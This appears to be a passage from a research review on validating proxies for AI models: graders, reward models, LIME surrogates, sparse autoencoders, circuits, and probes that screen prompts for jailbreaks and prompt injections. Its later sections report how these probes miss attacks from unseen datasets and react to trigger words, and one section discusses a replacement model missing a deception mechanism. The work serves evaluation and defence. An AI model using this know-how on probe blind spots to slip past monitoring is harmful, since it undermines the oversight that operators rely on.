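Developers of reward models commonly use benchmarks built by other teams, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) do. Such benchmarks can still share origins with the training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 decided which response counts as correct for some RewardBench prompts, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences would have the same labeler in training and testing for those prompts. Malik and colleagues report that most earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from popular evaluations, whereas RewardBench 2 uses new human prompts. The case for step 4 is therefore stronger with a score on RewardBench 2 than with one on the original RewardBench.

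Graders can reach step 5 with fairly little effort. If a grader only marks the responses in one study, people can mark a sample of those same responses. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct, did this with 1,000 responses. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), on generating unusual research ideas, did it with ten pairs of research reports. The step depends on how relevant the examples are, not how many there are, so a step 5 score can still be very imprecise. With ten pairs, the agreement of 68% has an interval from 54% to 80%.

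Two other graders stay on step 2 because the human labels used to check them also influenced which grader was chosen. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used one human study of 40 maths questions both to choose its grader and to check it. According to Weon and Kang, the grader for JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get around a model's safeguards, was chosen by its agreement with about 300 human labels.

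| Kind | Paper or proxy | Step | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | LIME | 1 | The suggested estimate of faithfulness uses the same altered copies as the fit |
| Surrogate | LIME for energy systems | 1 | R² on the altered copies around each test case (step 3 if those copies are fresh) |
| Surrogate | Burger | 3 | 3,000 altered inputs for fitting and "an independent set of 4,500" for scoring |
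| Probe | Azaria and Mitchell | 4 | Training on several datasets, testing on another, as Stacey and colleagues describe it |
| Probe | *Latent Undertow* | 4 | Retraining on 28 datasets and testing on the 29th, for each dataset in turn |
| Probe | *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* | 3 and 4 | A table of AUROC on the training dataset's own test data and on other datasets |
| Probe | *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* | 3, with 4 in an appendix | The appendix trains on one set of maths problems and tests on another |
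| Reward model | PrivacyAlign | 3 | 200 held-out comparisons from its own dataset |
| Reward model | VR-Thinker | Between 3 and 4 | New prompts, but some of the same video generators and the same annotation guidelines |
| Reward model | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | 4, if no overlap | The evaluation section names outside benchmarks, including JudgeBench |
| Reward model | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 4, if no overlap | An appendix lists outside benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 |
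| Grader | *Justified or Just Convincing?* | 2 | The human study serves "to determine which rater configurations most closely approximate human behavior" |
| Grader | JailbreakBench's grader | 2 | About 300 human labels decided the choice, in Weon and Kang's account |
| Grader | *SciIntBench* | 5 | Three people labelled a sample of the benchmark's own responses |
| Grader | *The Alien Space of Science* | 5 | Experts compared "the same reports compared by the GPT-5.5 judge" |

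The step 5 placements assume that nobody adjusted the grader after seeing the human labels. If someone did, those scores belong at step 2.

### What a proper census would need

A census begins with a sampling frame, the list of papers from which the researchers draw. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of technical reports on open-weight language models, defines its frame exactly. It starts from the 171 model architectures in one dated version of a public software library, applies fixed rules that leave 64 eligible reports, and draws 40 of them at random within groups of years.

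For proxy models, the sampling frame could be every paper at a set of named venues over a fixed period that relies on one of the four kinds of proxy. Searching only titles and abstracts would find papers about graders but could miss papers that use a grader to measure something else, since these may mention it only in the methods section. These papers probably validate their graders less often, so leaving them out would make validation look more common than it is. System cards need a separate sample because some of the proxies that matter most in practice may never appear in a conference paper.

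Each kind of proxy also needs its own fairly large random sample of papers. If the true share is near half, a sample of 38 papers gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Narrowing that to plus or minus 10 points takes about 96 papers per kind, or 384 across the four kinds.

The coding rules must specify which score counts as the headline, for example the first accuracy figure in the abstract. They must also cover tests that are hard to place on the scale. *Structured but Silent* (2026) scores a probe on a main test set of 920 queries and on 220 more with misleading wording. Two careful coders could disagree about whether those 220 come from a new source. It would be safer to record where the prompts, responses and labels came from, and then use those records to assign each test a step on the scale.

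Coders should also record what each score covers. In *Latent Undertow*, 22 of the 29 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a single-dataset AUROC can be computed for only seven. Graders that make several decisions before producing a label raise a similar problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had people check the final labels behind its main results, because the individual decisions could mostly be right while their combination was wrong. A coding sheet with one box for "human validation" would not show whether people had checked the final labels or the individual decisions.

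Two people should code each paper independently, and a third should settle disagreements. In Yang and colleagues' audit of 110 papers, pairs of human coders agreed 80% to 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper uses automatic metrics. Agreement on a five-step scale would probably be lower. The census should report the level of agreement before the third coder settles any disagreements.

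Language models could do much of the reading. *The novelty exposed* uses two models from different developers, and a third to settle disagreements. Every code needs a verbatim quotation, which a script then looks for in the paper. The script catches invented quotations, but a model can misunderstand a real sentence it quotes, and no person has yet checked the study's codes. Another problem is that converting papers to plain text can destroy tables. Yang and colleagues found that it destroyed most of them, and the language model extracted an average of 4.3 grader-human comparisons per paper from the damaged text, while people found 13.9. Many accuracy scores appear only in tables, so the coders in a census, whether people or models, would need to see the original pages.

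Finally, the census needs separate codes for "not done" and "not reported". The first applies when a paper states, or its released code shows, that the researchers ran no shifted test. The second applies when neither the paper nor the code settles the question. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 20 report a shifted score, 35 make clear that they tested only on data from the fitting source, and 45 leave it unclear. The share that ran a shifted test is then between 20% and 65%. Merging the two codes would put the share that ran no such test at 80%, which could be much too high. Papers that cite another team's validation also need a separate code, because that validation concerns different data. Asking the researchers behind the 45 unclear papers would be the simplest way to narrow the range.

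## Testing surrogate explainers near the case and outside the training data

Researchers usually score a LIME surrogate on the altered copies they used to fit it. The earlier calculation showed that overfitting barely inflates that score, but most of the copies are far from the case the surrogate is supposed to explain.

### How LIME produces its score

For a table of data, such as census records, LIME follows the same procedure as for text, with a different way of altering the case. It makes 5,000 copies of the record by default and replaces their values with random ones that follow the spread of each feature in the training data. After querying the original model on every copy, it fits the linear model with a weight on each copy z that shrinks with its distance d from the original record x:

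π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

Researchers then usually report R² on those copies as the surrogate's fidelity.

The width σ determines how local the explanation is. LIME's default is 0.75 × √n, where n is the number of features. If a copy differs from the record by one standard deviation on every feature, and distances are measured in standard deviations, then d² = n and σ² = 0.5625n. The copy therefore keeps exp(−1/0.5625), or 17%, of the full weight however many features there are, even though it could describe a very different person. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) conclude in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width cannot be regarded as truly local.

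This R² is still a common measure of fidelity. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, the study of energy systems, uses it for LIME but reports fidelity scores, such as 1.00 for fault detection, only for SHAP. SHAP, another explanation method, divides a prediction among the features. These contributions are supposed to add up to the prediction, so a score near 1 is almost guaranteed.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) also measures fidelity as R² on the altered copies. It replaces LIME's linear model with a neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of sharp ones. On a dataset of California house prices, average fidelity rose from 0.297 with the linear model to 0.890 with an ordinary tree and 0.960 with the neural one. On another housing dataset, the linear model did best, with 0.865 against 0.713 for the neural tree. The paper's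 formula counts distant copies as much as close ones, and it doesn't require testing on fresh copies. Fresh copies matter more here than for ordinary LIME, because a flexible tree can fit the copies it was trained on much more closely than a line can, so some of the improvement might disappear on new copies from the same neighbourhood.

### Agreement close to the case

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more direct test. After the surrogate is built, the tester draws new points evenly from a sphere of a chosen radius around the case and checks how well the surrogate and the original model agree on them. Repeating this with different radii shows whether agreement gets better or worse close to the case.

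Laugel and colleagues measured how well LIME agreed with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. LIME produced nearly the same sloping line for three widely separated points, although the forest's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each of them. Agreement was clearly worse at small radii around a point than at large ones. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to how LIME samples. It draws from the spread of the whole dataset, whichever case it is explaining, and relies on weighting nearby samples more heavily to make the fit local.

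Narrowing the width raised average agreement near the case from 0.89 to 0.96 on the crescents (1 is perfect), but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset. A different sampling method searches outwards from the case for the closest point where the model's answer changes, then samples around that point. It raised agreement to 0.97 on the crescents and 0.85 on the credit data.

Burger ran a similar test in 2026 and measured how much the near-case errors affect the overall score. The target model was a small neural network trained on 2,000 points in two noisy crescents. Burger selected 50 cases to explain where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each case, Burger added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 of the resulting points and scored it on 4,500 others. The error is the squared difference between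 the two models' probabilities, and the skill score compares it with the error of a constant guess at the network's average output.

| Distance from the case | Share of scoring points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate has an overall skill of 0.742, but near the case being explained, it is only modestly better than a constant prediction. At the exact points Burger wanted to explain, its probability was off by 0.19 on average.

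The shape of the noise explains why the overall score hides this. In two dimensions, the chance that a standard Gaussian point falls within distance r of its centre is

P(d < r) = 1 − e^(−r²/2)

For r = 0.3 this is 4.4%, and for r = 0.7 it is 21.7%, which matches the shares in the table. The overall error is the average of the regional errors, weighted by these shares:

0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.054

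If the error within 0.3 of the case doubled, the overall figure would rise only to about 0.058.

Points near the case become rarer as the number of features grows. With five features, only about one Gaussian point in 8,000 lies within 0.3 of the centre, so a set of 5,000 copies would more often than not contain none. A radius of 0.3 is stricter in five dimensions than in two, and Burger notes that these radii may not suit other models. Even so, a tester who wants to measure agreement close to the case will usually have to generate points there deliberately.

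Two features of the design probably make the gap larger than in ordinary use. First, Burger's surrogates have no distance weights. The weighting formula above, with LIME's default width, would raise the points within 0.3 from 4.4% of the total weight to about 12%. Second, all 50 cases sit on the decision boundary, where the network's output can change quickly and a surrogate fitted to a wide area is most likely to be wrong. A case deep inside one crescent might show little or no gap, but people often want an explanation because a decision was close.

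### Altered records that could not exist

The original model's behaviour on impossible inputs can also affect a surrogate. Burger took 250 cases from a census dataset and added independent Gaussian noise to five numerical features: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. This produced physically impossible records 72.9% of the time, mostly because a capital gain or loss became negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%.

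Adding noise to zero values explains most of the impossible copies. If a person has neither capital gains nor losses, symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 1 − 0.5² = 75% of copies. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible copies.

The 73% does not measure LIME. When Burger ran LIME's own generator on a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the copies were physically impossible. But the copies were often unusual. A detector that flagged 10% of real held-out records flagged 36% of them.

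Burger then scored the LIME surrogates on the 50 real held-out records closest to each case. Surrogates fitted to LIME's copies had a squared error of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. The most important feature differed between the two kinds of surrogate in 90% of cases, while drawing a second sample of real records changed it in only 8%. LIME's copies differ from real records in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish which difference mattered.

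A good fidelity score does not show which explanation is right. Burger made a smaller change to the sampling by shuffling each feature separately among the resampled records. The most important feature changed in 20% of cases, but the error barely moved (0.0066 against 0.0064). Surrogates with almost equal fidelity can therefore assign quite different feature weights, which are what readers of the explanation care about.

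### How local a local explanation needs to be

A LIME explanation only needs to match the model near the case it explains, so some tests far from that case are unfair. For example, if LIME explains why a bank's model rejected one applicant, poor agreement with the model on applicants with ten times the income is not a fault in the explanation.

But the same argument counts against the usual score. In Burger's experiment, 78% of the points used to compute the overall score were at least 0.7 away from the case. If the explanation only has to hold close to the case, most of the evidence for it comes from outside the region it describes.

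Testing a surrogate near the case also leaves open how large the region should be. For a smooth model, a small enough region almost guarantees a good fit. If a model outputs x², the best straight line leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained for inputs between 0 and 2, and less than 0.1% for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. But the line fitted to the narrower range may be useless to someone who wants to know what would happen if x fell to 0.5. With a random forest, whose output changes in steps, a small enough region often contains no steps, so the surrogate gives every feature a weight of zero.

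Raw error can also make a surrogate look better than it is in a small region. Shrestha and colleagues fitted surrogates at several widths and scored each on 50,000 samples generated at the same width. For a random forest on a wine dataset, LIME's typical error was 0.041 at a width of 0.1 and 0.376 at the default width. Fitting the surrogate at the scale of interest probably helps, but the forest's output also varies less within a small region, so even a constant prediction would have a smaller error there. Burger's skill score corrects for this by comparing the surrogate with a constant on the same points.

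The right region to test depends on how the reader plans to use the explanation. A rejected applicant may want to know which realistic changes would reverse the decision, so the test should use records with those changes. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats similar applicants needs a test on real records close to the case. Burger makes a similar distinction between plausible records and hypothetical changes, and recommends reporting agreement across the neighbourhood separately from agreement near the case.

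### Simplified versions of a whole network

Some surrogates imitate a network's internal computation across many inputs. Researchers hope to use them to predict how the network will behave in unfamiliar situations, so calling such a surrogate accurate implies that it also agrees with the network on inputs outside the data it was fitted to.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. The model had to predict which closing bracket comes next, which depends on an opening bracket at least ten positions earlier. There were three main kinds of test string:

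- **Seen structures:** patterns of opening and closing that appeared in training, filled with different bracket types.
- **Unseen structures:** new patterns within the same depth limit.
- **Unseen depths:** strings nested more deeply than any in training.

The original models were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which earlier tokens to use. In one method, they ran 1,000 training strings through the model, found the few directions in which the attention vectors varied most, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on almost 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures, their predictions diverged considerably. The original still predicted correctly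 where the simplified version often did not, so studying only the simplified version would have led someone to underestimate the original.

The discarded directions seem to have carried information that mattered mainly on harder strings. The simplified vectors still showed, for example, whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but they lost finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unusual strings when choosing the directions could narrow the gap in some cases. Some of the gap might remain, because a feature can be important for generalisation but account for little of the variation.

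Another simplification, which used no data, made the model attend only to the highest-scoring earlier token instead of spreading its attention over several. It matched the original closely on seen and unseen structures, but was slightly more accurate than the original on unseen depths. This is also a failure of fidelity, and it may be the more dangerous kind for a safety case because the simplification would succeed on inputs where the real network makes mistakes.

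A second experiment used larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When researchers simplified a single attention head (one of several attention units in a layer), the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. For one head, agreement on such words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, so a change in the input that looks large to a person doesn't always reduce the surrogate's agreement with the original. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

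### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Researchers now more often simplify a network with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. A transcoder is similar but predicts the output of a whole computational block from the block's input (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Substituting a transcoder for every such block creates a replacement model, which researchers can trace step by step.

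Fidelity scores for surrogate explainers often come from inputs similar to the training data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that each replacement layer explains more than 60% of the variance on randomly sampled data. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 blocks of an image generator and compared the results on 512 prompts. The replacement kept the composition and style of the images but lost fine textures and small objects, so it is probably good enough for studying how the generator places objects but much less so for studying how it draws texture.

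*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested its replacement models on the study's own prompts, 50 for each stage. The smallest replacement chose the same next token as the original model 98.7% of the time. This score is relevant because the study uses the replacement to explain what the original model does on those same prompts. A researcher who used the replacement on a different kind of prompt would need to test it again.

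Even a mathematical guarantee can stop at the edge of the scoring distribution. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, substitute a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction for the activations at one layer and bound the original model's expected prediction loss:

loss of original ≤ loss of proxy + ε + Δ · η

Here ε is the average difference in loss that the reconstruction causes, η is the share of inputs that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. The full bound adds margins for sampling error. All the terms come from held-out text, and the proof assumes that this text has the same distribution as the text the guarantee covers. The bound counts as informative once it beats uniform guessing among all tokens, which is an easy standard to meet.

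Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied how dictionaries perform on text that differs from the data they were fitted to. A dictionary learns the directions that a model's activations occupy on the fitting data. Activations on a new kind of input may occupy other directions, and the dictionary can't reconstruct any part of them that lies outside the directions it learned. In a toy network, reconstruction error grew steadily as the researchers moved the inputs away from the fitting data.

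Lim and colleagues also tested two older language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false statements. The main results give scores only on these shifted texts, so they can't show how much each shift reduced fidelity. The effect of adjusting the dictionary gives indirect evidence. On the prompts that provoke false statements, using a transcoder's reconstruction changed GPT-2's prediction loss by 0.047. After the dictionary was adjusted with about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new source, the change was only 0.001. For Pythia on newer web text, the adjustment made almost no difference (0.028 before and 0.027 after). How much an unsuitable dictionary reduces fidelity therefore seems to vary a great deal between models and texts.

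A surrogate can fail on inputs that combine familiar concepts in new ways. In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, but sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features for each input separately, succeeded.

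*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes using sparse autoencoder features to adjust an image classifier. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on unlabelled images from each target dataset, the adjustment improved accuracy on all six datasets. A general-purpose autoencoder reconstructed one dataset, CUB-200, so badly that the unexplained variance was 1.93 times the total, equivalent to an R² of −0.93. Using it there lowered accuracy by about 3% in one test and 6% in another. The researchers propose checking the reconstruction error on new images and skipping the adjustment when the error is too high. This check needs no labels, so it takes little effort to run on any new source.

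Which of two simplifications is more accurate can also depend on the measure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a method that keeps only some of a model's own neurons and trains a linear map to correct the result. This method matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed its activations much less accurately. A report on fidelity therefore needs to state both the inputs tested and what the surrogate reproduces, such as predictions or activations.

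### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe performs a particular task. To test one, they disable the rest of the network and see how much of the behaviour survives. With m for the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the usual score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a network with every component disabled.

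Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits using several versions of the same task and tested each circuit on the other versions. The versions differed modestly, for example by putting a sentence in the passive or adding another person to it. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In total, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded.

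One of the worst drops occurred on a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on new questions of that kind but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect its results. On a simpler task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

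Fitting an explanation to a mixture of tasks raises its scores but can make it misleading. A circuit found on arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit found on the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. A researcher could easily conclude from these high scores that the model has one mechanism for both tasks, but most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits.

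Some circuits carry over to new data. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) identified a circuit for answering questions from a supplied passage. Disabling it reduced accuracy more than disabling a random circuit did, including on three other question sets. This shows that the model needs those components for the new questions, but not that they would be enough on their own, which is what the faithfulness score measures.

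These limits matter most when researchers search a replacement model for something, such as a deception circuit, and don't find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that this shows only that they did not find the mechanism in the proxy. The original model could still contain one that the replacement failed to reproduce or that no test prompt activated. High agreement between the two models on ordinary prompts does little to exclude either possibility. A better test would measure agreement on prompts that give the model a reason to deceive, then disable or alter the suspected components in the original to see whether its behaviour changes as the replacement predicts.

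## Testing harmful-input probes on datasets they have not seen

A probe that screens prompts for a deployed language model will receive attacks from sources its developers never collected data from. To estimate how well it will detect them, researchers can train the probe on several datasets and test it on one left out of training. Probes that score almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the training datasets do much worse on this test, although the usual way of computing the score may exaggerate the drop.

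### What a probe can learn from pooled datasets

Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The malicious ones include requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injections, which hide instructions to the model in material it reads, such as an email. The benign ones include everyday questions and emails from the Enron archive. Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the end of the user's message.

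Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Eleven of these contain only one class (six malicious, five benign), so a probe can do well on random splits by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. With datasets of these sizes, a classifier that used only the source dataset, scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in it, would label 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of 0.97. The real probe's cross-validation AUROC of 0.996 is not much higher, so it is weak evidence that the probe detects malicious intent.

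A prompt's source dataset is easy to identify from the model's activations. Fomin trained a second classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% of the time using the same raw activations as the main probe. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A probe could therefore rely on the source, but these results don't show that it does.

### The leave-one-dataset-out test

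The test removes the clue by making sure that the probe has never seen the source it is tested on:

1. Merge datasets that share an origin, and delete prompts that appear in more than one dataset. (Fomin merged Gandalf into Mosscap because both ask a model to give up the same password, but kept the duplicates.)
2. Fix the layer, token position, classifier settings and threshold without using the test results.
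3. Leave out one dataset and train a new probe on all the others.
4. Score every prompt in the left-out dataset with that probe.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other datasets.
6. Report the results for each dataset. For a single summary figure, pool all the scores and compute one AUROC.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the pooled AUROC was 0.912, 8.4 points below the cross-validation figure. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The cross-validation AUROC was at least 0.996 for all four models.

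The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. For the six datasets with official test splits, it also gives the accuracy of a probe trained on other prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 42.8% |
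| InjecAgent | Injections in tool responses | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | – | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | – | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks | 91% | – | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
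| Qualifire | Mixed | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | Emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | – | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | Varied prompts | 0% | – | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | – | 98.0% |
| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | – | 99.6% |

The drop ranges from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on Jayavibhav, where random guessing would score 50%. An operator could therefore learn little from an average about how the probe will do on a particular new source. Results on the same dataset also vary between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, but the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

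Leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for jailbreaks and for injections.

### Removing the shortcuts

If probes fail on new sources because they recognise the old ones, removing the features that identify a source should help. Fomin looked for such features in a probe that reads sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. For each feature j, the retention score is

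r_j = min over datasets i of (weight of j with i left out) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A score near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) scored below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. A low score doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. For example, a feature that correctly detects password extraction could lose most of its weight when the only dataset of password attacks is left out.

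Removing all 14 features barely changed the result on new datasets. The average AUROC over the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features may carry the same information about the source, or the 14 may never have contributed to the gap. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause it.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

- Four ways of reweighting the datasets, attack categories or classes changed the overall result by between −1.0 and 0 points.
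- Adversarial training, which penalises a network if another classifier can tell which dataset a prompt came from, gained 0.4 points but gave unstable results.
- Deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset cost 1.75 points.
- Setting the shortcut features to zero on Gemma gained 0.7 points.

Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Fomin concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about malicious intent. Some overlap is inevitable with these datasets, because any direction that separates AdvBench from Dolly also separates malicious prompts from benign ones, even if the probe has learned to detect only malicious intent. Collecting benign and malicious prompts in the same format would probably help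 more than trying to remove the overlap afterwards.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The pooled AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, and a second probe gives a malicious prompt 0.5 and a benign one 0.1. Each probe ranks its own prompts perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 1. Pooling the scores puts the second probe's malicious prompt (0.5) below the first probe's benign one (0.6), and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

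*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias AUROC badly for this reason. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, identify a systematic cause. Leaving out a positive example makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, so a model that leans towards the training average gives that example a slightly lower score. The reverse happens for negatives. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation. Also removing a random training example of the opposite class each time brought the average back to about 0.5.

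The malicious share of the training data also changes in Fomin's test, rising from 47% to 52% when Dolly is left out and falling to 41% when Mosscap is left out. However, Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which probably cancels most of the effect of these changes. The probes still differ in other ways, and the best threshold for individual left-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

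*Latent Undertow* gives a rough idea of how much pooling scores across datasets lowers AUROC. On its seven mixed datasets, a linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.814 within individual datasets and was 0.796 on the pooled scores, about two points lower. For a small neural network, the drop was about ten points, from 0.844 to 0.747. Pooling may therefore only slightly lower the AUROC of simple linear probes like Fomin's, but the size of the drop in Fomin's own data is unknown.

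Pooling cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy also falls when each dataset is compared only with itself. On Fomin's five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, average accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset being tested was left out of training. Some of that drop comes from a poorly placed threshold, but an operator who must set one threshold for all traffic would have the same problem.

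Accuracy is the only measure available for single-class datasets, and it can be misleading. The Llama probe scored 98.9% on InjecAgent, but none of Fomin's all-benign datasets consists of tool use, so the probe might flag anything that contains a tool call. *Latent Undertow* includes benign tool-use data. Its linear probe flagged every InjecAgent attack, but also 92.7% of the harmless prompts in one tool-use dataset and 99.6% in another. A better design would hold out one attack dataset and one benign dataset together and score both with the same probe. Fomin's six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets would give 30 such pairs, and AUROC could be computed for each because it would contain both classes.

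The leave-one-out test can also be too harsh. A probe tested on Mosscap has not been trained on any attempts to extract a password, but the finished probe would be trained on all 17 datasets, which include thousands of them. Retraining with 4, 8, 12 and 16 datasets would show whether accuracy on new datasets is still rising as the training data become more varied. If it is, the leave-one-out figure underestimates the finished probe's accuracy.

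### Trigger words, phrasing and position

*False Sense of Security* used much less varied training data and found a much larger drop in accuracy. Each probe was trained on one malicious and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, and was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. But a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca detected only 29.0% of the prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, and some other probes detected almost no malicious prompts from unseen datasets.

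These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold on all-malicious datasets, so the probes may have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than the figures suggest. The training data may also explain much of the sharp drop in accuracy. Alpaca consists of instructions, as does most of AdvBench, while one of the two malicious training sets contains forbidden questions. A probe could separate that set from Alpaca by learning that questions are malicious and instructions are benign, and it would then label AdvBench's instructions harmless.

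The study's other experiments test more directly what the probes respond to. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so phrasing clearly affected the results. However, the comparison doesn't include harmful prompts reworded in the same way, so it can't show whether the probes would still detect harm in unfamiliar phrasing.

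The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so classifying those prompts hardly requires a model's internal representations. When asked directly, the language models themselves correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in four datasets, so they can evidently recognise harm in these prompts, and the probes had learned something else.

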